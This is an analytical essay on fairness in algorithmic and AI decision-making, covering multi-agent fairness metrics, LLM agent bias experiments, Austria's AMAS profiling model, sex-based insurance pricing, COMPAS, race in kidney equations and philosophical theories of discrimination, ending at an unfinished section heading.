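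An employer could use this to argue that its model reacted to class, which neither British nor US employment law protects, but the defence is not very strong. If a model marks down names held mostly by Black applicants because the names sound poor, it is using a proxy for race, and the applicants can still claim indirect discrimination where the law allows it. On Hu's account, associations between race and poverty are also part of what race is in the United States. The associations that the auditor regards as contamination would then be part of what she set out to measure.

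A test that finds no difference can still miss unequal treatment. Tonneau and colleagues found almost no average difference between Black and white users when names signaled race, but often found one when dialect or an explicit label did. A company that tests its hiring model only by changing names could therefore miss a penalty for applicants who write in African American English. It would also miss what happened to Anna, because changing her name leaves the three-year break in her file.

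## Software agents that have no race, sex or age of their own

The audits of hiring models tested how programs treat people. In a multi-agent system, the parties that do well or badly may also be programs, such as delivery robots competing for space on a pavement or language-model agents haggling over a used car. An algorithmic agent, considered apart from anyone it acts for, has no sex or religion. To prevent discrimination among such agents, someone has to decide which of their features deserve protection.

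### Protected attributes for agents

*Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea of a protected characteristic from the UK's Equality Act and redefines it as any feature that people have decided should not disadvantage an agent. Its example is a city where some cars have human drivers and others drive themselves. The self-driving cars analyse traffic in real time and coordinate with one another, so they reach a hospital sooner. If people think this is unfair, they can make "has a human driver" a protected attribute, and perhaps give human drivers their own lanes.

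Formally, each agent has a list of attributes, a set of available actions, a policy and a reward function. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. The reward function gives a number for each change of state, such as a higher number for a quicker arrival. A transition function, which all the agents share, gives the probability of each next state once they have acted. Together with the starting state, these determine the probability P(r) of each possible course of events, or run. The expected reward of agent i is its average total reward, weighted by those probabilities:

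E[Rᵢ] = Σᵣ P(r) × Rᵢ(r)

La Malfa and colleagues then adapt three measures of fairness, each of which requires equal expected rewards:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Any two agents that differ in the protected attribute and share every other attribute |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each agent and its counterpart in a second system, where every agent's protected attribute is reversed and everything else is the same |
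| Conditional statistical parity | The same pairs as demographic parity, but only among agents that share a legitimate factor, such as a certain top speed |

### Problems with the definitions

To measure how far a system is from demographic parity, La Malfa and colleagues add up the differences across all the matched pairs:

D = Σ (E[Rᵢ] − E[Rⱼ])

Here i has the protected attribute and j does not. Suppose a hatchback with a human driver has an expected reward of 6 and a matching self-driving hatchback has 10, while a van with a human driver has 10 and a matching self-driving van has 6. The differences are −4 and +4, so their sum, D, is zero even though the rewards are unequal in both pairs. Adding the absolute differences would give 8. The total also grows with the number of pairs, so a hundred pairs with a gap of 0.1 give the same result as one pair with a gap of 10, which taking an average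 would avoid.

This version of demographic parity is also much narrower than the usual one, which compares whole groups. If every human driver in the city has a slow car, every self-driving car is fast, and speed is one of the recorded attributes, there are no matching pairs, so the system passes no matter how late the human drivers arrive. The definition also makes conditional statistical parity redundant, because any system that satisfies demographic parity for all matched pairs also satisfies it for those that share a legitimate factor.

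A more basic problem with the counterfactual definition is that, as written, it counts every system as counterfactually fair. The policy depends on the state of the environment, the reward function on two successive states, and the transition function on the state and the agents' actions. None of them takes the agent's attributes as an input. The counterfactual system keeps the same functions and starting state, so every run has the same probability and rewards as before. For example, if a driver spends 40 minutes stuck on the ring road, relabeling her car as self-driving doesn't change that time.

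This is a mathematical form of the argument that categories have no direct meaning for an algorithm. The label matters only once someone ties it to what an agent can do, for example by letting it affect the policy. But then the modeller has to say how this car would have behaved without a human driver, which is as contestable as saying how long Anna's career break would have been if she were a man.

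Reversing everyone's attribute at once makes the comparison even harder to interpret. For example, a city with one human driver and 99 self-driving cars becomes a city with 99 human drivers and one self-driving car. If that one car arrives earlier or later than before, the cause could be its switch to self-driving or the change in the traffic around it.

### Slow agents and fast agents

In later work, the attribute does affect what agents can do. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two teams gather berries on a grid. One team prefers red berries and the other blue. Agents plant and ripen bushes of their own colour and obstruct the other team. Half of each team can move every turn, and the other half only every second turn. La Malfa and colleagues compare this slowness to an impairment, and call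 it a "sensitive attribute" to avoid confusion with the legal term.

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts each policy towards actions that lead to higher rewards. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a common method of doing this in small steps. Fair-PPO adds a penalty for inequality. For demographic parity, the penalty is

α Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + β Σ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|

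R is the total reward an agent has collected, and V is the program's estimate of the reward it will collect from now on. The weights α and β determine how much past and expected inequality count. The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so a gap of +4 no longer cancels a gap of −4.

La Malfa and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1, trained each policy on 1,000 games and tested it on another 1,000. The best settings reduced demographic disparity by 50–60% compared with ordinary PPO. Larger weights did not always help, and counterfactual unfairness fell only when both weights were high. They suggest that fairness is harder to learn in the counterfactual test because it compares a game in which no agent is slow with one in which all are, so the two groups never meet.

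The gains in fairness were expensive:

| Measure | Fast agents' reward under the fairest policy | Slow agents' reward | Remaining unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −56% | −53% | 0.23 |
| Conditional statistical parity (two teams) | −57% | −54% | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Counterfactual fairness | −38% | −42% | 0.25 |

The slow agents lost about half of their reward, although the penalty was meant to help them. La Malfa and colleagues describe the result as a comparable sacrifice by both groups.

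Much of the apparent gain in fairness may also come from both groups collecting less reward. Suppose that under ordinary PPO the fast agents collect 100 points and the slow agents collect 60. After losses of 56% and 53%, they collect 44 and about 28. The gap has fallen from 40 points to 16, a reduction of 60%, but the slow agents still get only 64% as much as the fast ones, up from 60%. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many of them see nothing good in equality that leaves everyone worse off.

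One of the policies trained for counterfactual fairness raised the fast agents' reward by 5% and the slow agents' by 18%, but its unfairness score was 0.41. Anyone who cared about how much the slow agents collected would choose this policy over the fairest one.

### Telling an agent that it has a race

A label can affect a language-model agent directly, because the agent's instructions are part of its input. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) began each task by telling a model "from now on, you are" a person of a certain race, sex, religion or profession. The tasks, which included playing cards, planning housework and querying databases, did not depend on these traits. DeepSeek-V3's score in the card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the model was told it was someone from Africa. Scores on the technical tasks usually changed by only 2–5%.

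These results are mixed evidence of human stereotypes, though Cao and colleagues see signs of them. The original score of 71.2 came from a model with no assigned role, so part of the fall may be due to having any role at all. Comparing roles with each other is more informative, but the results differ between models. DeepSeek-V3 did better in the card game as a White person (77.0) than as a Black person (65.6), while GPT-4o-mini did better as a Black person (70.9) than as a White person (66.7). Qwen3's score fell by 23.8 points when it was assigned a White role. The models are also much less capable than current ones. Still, the experiment shows that the counterfactual test is meaningful for language-model agents, since changing the label alone can change what they do.

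Agents may also treat each other according to labels that mean nothing outside the system. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put agents from 15 models into arbitrary groups and showed them invented histories of how members had behaved. When the history was egalitarian, the agents showed almost no favouritism. They mostly copied what they had seen their group do and used the label to extend that behaviour to strangers. A label that is meaningless at first can therefore later determine how an agent fares, which is roughly what social scientists say happened with race.

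### Who is wronged when an agent does badly

It is not obvious that a slow berry-picking agent can be wronged. Its reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust its policy, and a developer could double every reward in the game without making any agent better off. The common view is that only people can be wronged in such cases. The victim might be the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) or someone the agents make decisions about.

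Much of the research assumes that software agents have no race, sex or age of their own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) judges a bargaining agent by whether it advances its principal's economic interests. *MAFE* (2025) criticises earlier work for considering fairness among agents, and instead measures fairness across the populations that agents serve in areas such as lending and health care.

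Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, supports the common view on the grounds that language-model agents lack consciousness, identity and moral experience, but still thinks it worth measuring whether agents address each other respectfully and explain their decisions. In a simulated negotiation over resources, tone and explanation affected whether agents accepted an offer, even when the proposed split was the same. So a principal could miss a favourable deal because the other side's agent was rude.

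People who think that agents themselves can be wronged have to reject Binkyte's premise. Some philosophers take seriously the possibility that AI systems could be conscious or have interests, and an agent with interests could itself be treated unfairly. La Malfa and colleagues' definitions would suit such an agent quite well, because they compare what agents get and do not mention principals. But La Malfa and colleagues do not claim that their agents have interests, and their traffic example is persuasive mainly because there are people in the cars. Few people would think the slow cars deserved their own lane if they were empty and ran an old version of the software.

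Even if agents had interests, their reward might be a poor measure of those interests. Race and sex would also be odd characteristics to protect, because an agent would be more likely to be treated worse for being an old version or for which company made it.

The common view that inequality does not harm software agents themselves seems right for present systems, and it affects what a developer should measure. If one company owns all the berry-picking agents and pools the berries, inequality among the agents harms nobody. If one firm has nine delivery robots and another has one, rewarding each robot equally gives the first firm nine times as much as the second. Equality among agents can therefore be pointless, or unfair to the people or firms they act for.

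### How a principal's characteristics reach the outcome

An agent can get a worse deal for women than for men without knowing the sex of the person it represents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer's and a seller's agent, could rehearse as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that depended on how well their agents did.

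The agents had no information about the characteristics of the people they acted for, yet those characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. Gender and personality both had substantial explanatory power, and their effects were sometimes the opposite of those in negotiations between people. A numerical summary of the instructions people gave the agents explained 63% of the variation. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and found that it varied predictably with people's characteristics.

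This resembles Anna's career break. If someone changed the principal's recorded sex and left her instructions alone, the agent would negotiate as before, but she might have written different instructions if she were a man. A direct discrimination claim would be difficult because neither agent used her sex. If a company offered everyone the same negotiating tool and women consistently got worse deals from it, they might have an indirect discrimination claim.

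A second experiment suggests that instructions may matter less. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, after interviews of less than ten minutes about what each person wanted. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. But the stronger Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the small Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated their deals just as fair.

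Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference. This may be because their participants wrote the whole strategy themselves, while Anthropic's answered questions in a short interview, which could have evened out differences in skill. The experiments also used different goods and models, so neither shows whether a person's instructions or choice of model matters more.

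If an agent's model affects the deals it gets, people who can afford better agents will get better deals. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) calls delegation to agents a new source of inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce other inequalities, especially the imbalance of power between online platforms and their users. Neither British nor EU law makes poverty a protected characteristic, so a poor person with a weak agent would have to show that the disadvantage was also linked to one that is protected, such as race or disability.

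An agent that knows something about its principal can act on stereotypes. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent that books a flight with two stops instead of a direct one because it assumes that a person like its user would not pay more. The user might never learn that a direct flight existed.

Other agents may also respond to the principal's identity. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, set up conversations between two copies of the same model and counted how often one copy adopted the other's answer after a disagreement. Copies of GLM 4.7 Flash did so more often when the other copy was identified as an assistant to a Black person than when it was identified as an assistant to a White person. GLM 4.7 Flash was the only one of the eight models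 to show a racial difference of this kind on all three sets of questions.

People also treat agents and humans differently. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people played a game in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points. Some players appeared to the others as "AI", although a human made every decision. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less than those who appeared as human. They were left out of slightly more agreements, but most of the gap arose because they got less when they were included. The gap was £0.16 a round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as acting for a human.

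If a software agent were offered worse terms in a real negotiation, the person it represents would bear the loss. Some people have more reason than others to use an agent, perhaps because a disability makes it hard for them to negotiate. A landlord who offered worse terms to anyone represented by software would be applying a neutral rule, but the rule might put disabled tenants at a particular disadvantage.

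### Bias that emerges in a group

When several agents jointly decide about a person, the group can be more biased than any of its members. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) asked groups of three language models to judge whether 763 German bank customers were bad credit risks and whether 488 people from the US census data described earlier earned more than $50,000 a year. The models discussed each case for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if they agreed. In one format, they responded to each other from the start. In the other, each wrote a draft alone and then revised it after reading the others' drafts.

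One measure of bias was the gap between a system's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women. Three of the groups that judged income show how varied the results were:

| Models | Gap for each model alone | Gap after open discussion | Gap after separate drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
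| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

Across all 20 groups, discussion usually reduced this gap slightly. The median change was −3% for income and −8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Some other measures rose much more in extreme cases, by up to about tenfold. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a bank cannot infer a group's bias from tests of its members.

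The individual examples are weaker evidence than they look. About a third of the people in the census data are women, so a sample of 488 probably includes about 160. Three or four different answers about those women could raise the first group's gap from 0.115 to 0.136. The largest percentage increases may also be misleading, because a few extra errors can make a near-zero gap ten times larger. The models had to give reasons when they worked in groups but were told not to when they worked alone, so some of the change could come from giving reasons rather than from the discussion.

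The conclusion is still plausible, because a group can be more biased than its members even without any discussion. Suppose three models each judge 80% of men and 70% of women correctly, and the majority decides. If the models make their mistakes about men independently, the majority is right about 89.6% of men, because two of the three are rarely wrong about the same man. If they all make the same mistakes about women, the majority is right about only 70% of women, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to almost 20. If instead the mistakes about women are independent and those about men are identical, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points.

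In principle, the bias of a group of models that votes can be traced to its members, but this requires knowing which cases each model gets wrong. The bias of a group that discusses its decisions is harder to predict, because one model's answer can change another's. In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026) reviewed 18 studies and reported that repeated debate can suppress minority views, and that giving agents roles can carry stereotypes from one agent's work into the next agent's. The studies measured fairness in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, and most did not test gender, race or age. A bank that wants to know whether its group of models treats women fairly will have to test the whole group on its own applicants.

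## Decisions in which a characteristic is used openly

Amazon did not intend its hiring model to mark women down, but other developers deliberately include a protected characteristic in a formula and defend the choice in public, usually on the grounds that it makes the predictions more accurate. That may well be true, but judging the choice also requires knowing what the characteristic stands for in the formula and what happens to the people whose scores it changes.

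### The Austrian employment service

In 2016 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a model that estimates each job seeker's chance of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published one of its equations, which gives the probability that a newly unemployed person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months.

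The equation starts from a base group of Austrian men under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling. They have no health impairment or care duties, live in a district with a good job market, and have worked steadily in services. Their total is 0.10. The equation adds or subtracts a coefficient for each difference from this group, and then converts the total z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ):

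| Difference from the base group | Coefficient | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30–49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |

Anyone with a chance above 66% went into a "high" group. A separate equation estimated each person's chance of working 180 days in the next two years, and anyone below 25% went into a "low" group. Everyone else was "medium", and the AMS planned to concentrate its support on them because it believed that expensive programmes made little difference to the others. Sources differ on what the low group would lose. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, write that the AMS would pass these people to outside providers and give them no support measures of its own. The trade publication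 PPC Land, reporting on a later court ruling, says they would have access to 90–95% of the measures, but not to the costly specialist training.

A lower score can therefore help someone. The equation adds 0.65 for a man from the base group who has been unemployed once before, for less than six months, perhaps because seasonal workers soon return to their old jobs. His total is 0.75 and his chance is 68%, so he goes into the high group and gets less support. A woman with the same record has a total of 0.61 and a chance of 65%, which puts her in the medium group. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction would move a woman out of the medium group, and she would lose support.

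The care-duties variable is harder to defend, because it applied only to women. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) reports that the AMS's president justified this by saying that care duties had little measurable effect on men's job prospects. A man raising two children alone would count as having no care duties, even if he found it hard to work evenings.

The AMS's general defence was that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, the coefficient for women reflects how employers treat them, along with any other differences between the sexes that the other inputs don't capture. Allhutter and colleagues reply that the prediction can be partly self-fulfilling, because if women in the low group get less training, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model is trained on those results. They also object that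 the model applies the same deduction to women in sectors where employers prefer women.

Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger depends on the threshold. An agency that wants to help people whom employers treat badly has good reason to record their protected characteristics, but much less reason to use that record to decide that helping them is not worth the money.

Achterhold and colleagues later tested the published equation on young job seekers in Vienna. It classified 67% of them correctly, and half of those it put in the high group did not find enough work. Among people who did not find enough work, it put women in the high group more often than men, by 19 percentage points. A correction that used each person's sex reduced the gap to 4 points but lowered accuracy to 64%. The original equation overrated women more often than men despite its deduction for being female,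 so the sign of a coefficient is a poor guide to whom a model favours. The result may not hold for the system as the AMS would have run it, because the AMS had separate models for young people and promised full support to under-25s whatever their group.

The labour minister, Kocher (2021), told parliament that AMAS did not award points for personal data. The equation was apparently an illustration, and the real system sorted people into cells, such as women over 50 with an apprenticeship and a certain work history, and gave everyone in a cell the same estimated chance of finding work. The objection largely still applies, because a person's sex helps determine their cell.

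The litigation that stopped AMAS concerned data protection, not discrimination. In August 2020 the Austrian data-protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, on the grounds that no law authorised this kind of profiling and that caseworkers might simply adopt the score. A federal court lifted the ban that December. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, annulled that judgment. On 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS, because caseworkers interviewed every job seeker and could override the score.

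Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, and describes the ruling as supporting "continued use" of the tool. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete the system in 2020, losing most of its roughly €2.5 million investment, and the head of the AMS says it will not revive the system. The courts never had to decide whether the −0.14 was sex discrimination.

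### Sex and insurance premiums

European insurers openly used sex to set prices for decades, and they had good statistics to support it. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women, so they paid more for cover. Women live longer than men, so a woman who bought an annuity (a guaranteed income for life) got less each month than a man who paid the same sum.

EU Directive 2004/113 banned sex-based differences in insurance premiums in principle but let member states keep them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court held that an exemption with no time limit contradicted the directive's own aim of equal premiums, but it did not dispute the data. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General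 who advised the court, went further, arguing that sex was a convenient stand-in for things that are harder to measure, such as how people drive, eat and work, and that insurers could not use race in this way even if the statistics supported it.

The ruling moved costs from one group to another. Suppose that young men cost an insurer €1,500 a year on average and young women €1,000, and that it insures equal numbers of each. If the insurer cannot use sex or any proxy for it, everyone pays €1,250 before expenses. Young women now pay €250 more than before and young men €250 less, however carefully they drive. Kokott's argument implies that the insurer should find out who drives recklessly. Some insurers do this with a device in the car that records speed and braking, though drivers may reasonably dislike the surveillance.

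Insurers can also recover part of the difference through proxies. European Commission guidelines allow factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if they affect the risk in their own right. The economist Stephen McDonald studied British car insurance in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015) and found signs that, after the ban, young people's quotes depended more on whether men or women dominated their occupation. In the US, many states still let car insurers use sex, although California stopped allowing this in 2019.

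### Sex in a criminal risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the program that ProPublica investigated in Florida. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued, among other things, that the program's use of sex violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument.

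The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it used sex only for norming, which means ranking a defendant against other people of the same sex. The developer kept the formula secret, so the court could not check either claim.

The two uses have opposite effects. If being male is a risk factor, a man scores higher than a woman with the same record, whereas with norming he scores lower. Women's raw scores are generally lower, so the same raw score might be higher than those of 65% of men and 85% of women. On a scale that divides each sex into ten equal bands, a man with that raw score gets a 7 and a woman gets a 9. If the state was right, the use of sex probably helped Loomis.

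The court allowed COMPAS to use sex in its scores. It reasoned that including sex made the scores more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The ruling gives the practice only limited support because Loomis did not bring an equal-protection claim, the usual constitutional challenge to a sex classification in the US, so the court never had to apply the demanding test that such claims involve. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required each report to warn them that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

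Removing sex would not have made the program neutral. The computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel found that women in the Florida data reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. A judge who relies on such scores without accounting for sex will treat some women as more dangerous than they are. But it is hard to justify to a man why he must spend longer in prison than a woman with an identical record because other men reoffend. The case for including sex is stronger when a score is used to decide who gets drug treatment or supervision than when it affects the length of a sentence.

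### Race in kidney equations

Kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Measuring directly how fast they filter is slow, so laboratories estimate the rate from the creatinine level, age and sex. For most of the 2010s many American laboratories also used race. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation was:

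eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.159 if Black

The equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Its race factor raised a Black patient's estimate by 16%, and an older equation raised it by 21%. Researchers had included the factor because Black participants in their studies had more creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys filtered equally fast. There was little evidence for the usual explanation, that Black people have more muscle.

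Consider a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5:

| Equation | If recorded as Black | If not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021, without race | 19.2 | 19.2 |

In the US, an adult can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function is 20 or less. Under the 2009 equation, this man qualified unless somebody had recorded him as Black, in which case he could not start until his kidneys got worse. There was no agreed rule about what to enter for a patient with one Black parent.

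In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended estimating kidney function with an equation refitted without race. The transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022 and later required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost.

The new equation is not more accurate for everybody. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared several equations with direct measurements in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). The old equation overestimated Black patients' filtration by a median of 3.7 and other patients' by 0.5. Deleting its race factor would have underestimated Black patients' filtration by 7.1. The new equation underestimates theirs by 3.6 and overestimates other patients' by 3.9, so it spreads the error across both groups. An underestimate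 can also do harm, for instance if a doctor gives too low a dose of a cancer drug or turns away a willing kidney donor. A better solution is to also measure cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle. Equations that used creatinine and cystatin C but not race were more accurate, and the gap between the groups was smaller.

Sex is still in the equation, and its effect is larger than race's was. A 60-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 3.5 gets an estimate of 14.3, compared with 19.2 for the man. Sex is also a proxy for muscle mass, so the estimate will be wrong for a very muscular woman or a frail man. Hardly anyone has campaigned to remove it, partly because the average difference in muscle between men and women is large and well established, while "Black" covers people of such varied ancestry and build that it is a poor guide to anyone's muscle mass.

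### Disrespect, demeaning and statistics

Most people would object to some accurate uses of race, so accuracy cannot be the only thing that matters. Philosophers disagree about what else matters.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it fails to respect someone as a person. A decision-maker can fail to respect a person by giving her interests less weight than other people's, or by not treating her as an individual who shapes her own life. The second failure occurs when the decision-maker ignores available evidence of the choices she has made, or judges her future choices in a way that belittles her ability to make them.

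This account fits the Loomis case quite well, because COMPAS predicts reoffending, which would be Loomis's own choice. A judge who thought Loomis was bound to reoffend because he was a man would disrespect him in Eidelson's sense, but a judge who gave full weight to his own history and treated his sex as minor evidence might not. The account is less useful for kidneys, because nobody chooses a creatinine level. Using the race factor could then be disrespectful only if the people who used it cared less about Black patients, and many of them believed that it made those patients' estimates more accurate. Eidelson can still say that the practice was wrong because of the harm it did, but that objection doesn't depend on disrespect.

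Deborah Hellman, another legal philosopher, argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people, which means treating them, from a position of some power or status, as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans depends on its social meaning, including how people have used it in the past, and not on anyone's intentions. Higher premiums for young men probably pass this test, because few people take them as a sign that men are inferior. The kidney equation is more suspect, because doctors in the era of slavery justified mistreating Black people by claiming that their bodies were different. Hellman's account helps explain why medicine dropped race from the equation and kept sex.

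The appeal to social meaning is less convincing as an explanation of why the Black patient had a complaint. He might never have seen the equation, and if he had, he would surely have minded the delay to his transplant more than the equation's social meaning. People also disagree about social meanings, so the appeal gives developers little guidance.

The third objection, and the one people make most readily, is that it is wrong to treat a person as a statistic. This objection applies to all insurance pricing, so anyone who objects only to the use of sex needs another reason. If an insurer ignores sex, a careful 19-year-old still pays for other 19-year-olds' crashes. Even if a device records her braking, the insurer sets her premium by what happened to other drivers who braked as she does. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer defends generalisation on the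 grounds that nearly every judgment about a person relies on experience of others.

The objection is stronger against AMAS, which gave the same number to everyone in a cell. A caseworker could add what the model left out, such as a person's motivation, debts or housing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which may include statistics about that person's group. On that reading, including sex did not in itself wrong anyone, but ignoring a single father's care duties wronged him because the AMS could have asked about them.

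### When a language model should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that it is often a mistake to count any difference between groups as bias, as most audits of language models do. For example, US law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a model that denies this is wrong rather than fair. A model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed.

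The study uses eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, with factual questions about religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four are normative, with questions whose answers depend on values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In one legal question, a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the model has to choose which item the shop may forbid an interviewee to wear. The shop may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

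In each benchmark, the right answer distinguishes between two groups in 1,000 questions and treats them alike in the other 1,000. Suppose that in the first set a model picks the right group A times, the wrong group B times and "no difference" C times, and that in the second set it wrongly picks one group D times and the other E times. The scores are:

Difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

Contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

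A model with A = 600, B = 100, C = 300 and D + E = 200 scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both. Wang and colleagues describe contextual awareness as the share of the model's distinctions that are warranted, but the score leaves out B, so the 100 cases in which the model distinguished between the groups the wrong way round do not lower it.

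They tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on ordinary fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on them but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias, including the warning from Tamkin and colleagues' audit that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, nearly always reduced difference awareness. Some models that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither". Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make more of them where they should not. Karvonen and Marks's method of suppressing race and sex inside a model may also reduce difference awareness, because if it works as intended, it could remove what the model needs to answer the hijab question.

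The descriptive results are more persuasive, because a low score on the normative benchmarks may only mean that the model disagrees with the researchers. In one, the model is asked whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans as management analysts, and "no additional effort is needed for either group" is marked wrong. Many Americans would give that answer on principle. Wang and colleagues accept that people can dispute these values, and advise users to choose the benchmarks they agree with and not to average the eight scores.

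The legal benchmark also has only 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times, and reflects US law at the end of 2024. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does when it writes a reference or screens applicants. Much more capable models have since replaced the ten that Wang and colleagues tested.

Later audits mostly leave the question open because they still test only for differences that should not be there. Vohra and Ravikiran found in 2026 that newer models scored Black and white job applicants almost identically. The models may have recognised that race was irrelevant to the job, or they may equally have ignored race in a way that would also make them fail the hijab question. An employer who wants to use such a model for advice on religious accommodation would have to test whether it disregards a characteristic when it is irrelevant and considers it when it is relevant.

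## Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

Whether a characteristic is relevant is harder to judge when the decision is about who gets hurt. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a self-driving car that can swerve left and hit an eight-year-old girl or swerve right and hit an 80-year-old grandmother. Whoever it hits will die, and if it doesn't swerve it will kill both. Many people would spare the girl, because the grandmother has already had a full life.

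Lin replies that the engineering profession's standards rule this out. The IEEE, an association of more than 400,000 engineers and other technical professionals, has a code of ethics that commits its members not to discriminate by race, religion, gender, disability, age and several other characteristics. Age can be relevant, as when a film director needs a child to play a child, but Lin sees nothing comparable in the crash. He thinks sparing the girl because of her age would be wrong in the same way as sparing someone because of her race.

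The code does not settle the matter. It governs how engineers treat people, and applying it to what their cars do requires a further argument. The two sides also disagree about whether age is relevant in the first place. The girl would lose perhaps seventy years of life and the grandmother ten, while a person's race makes no such difference. But Lin doesn't think a developer can escape the problem by refusing to choose, because driving straight on kills two people instead of one, and a random choice ignores reasons that might matter.

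### The German rule

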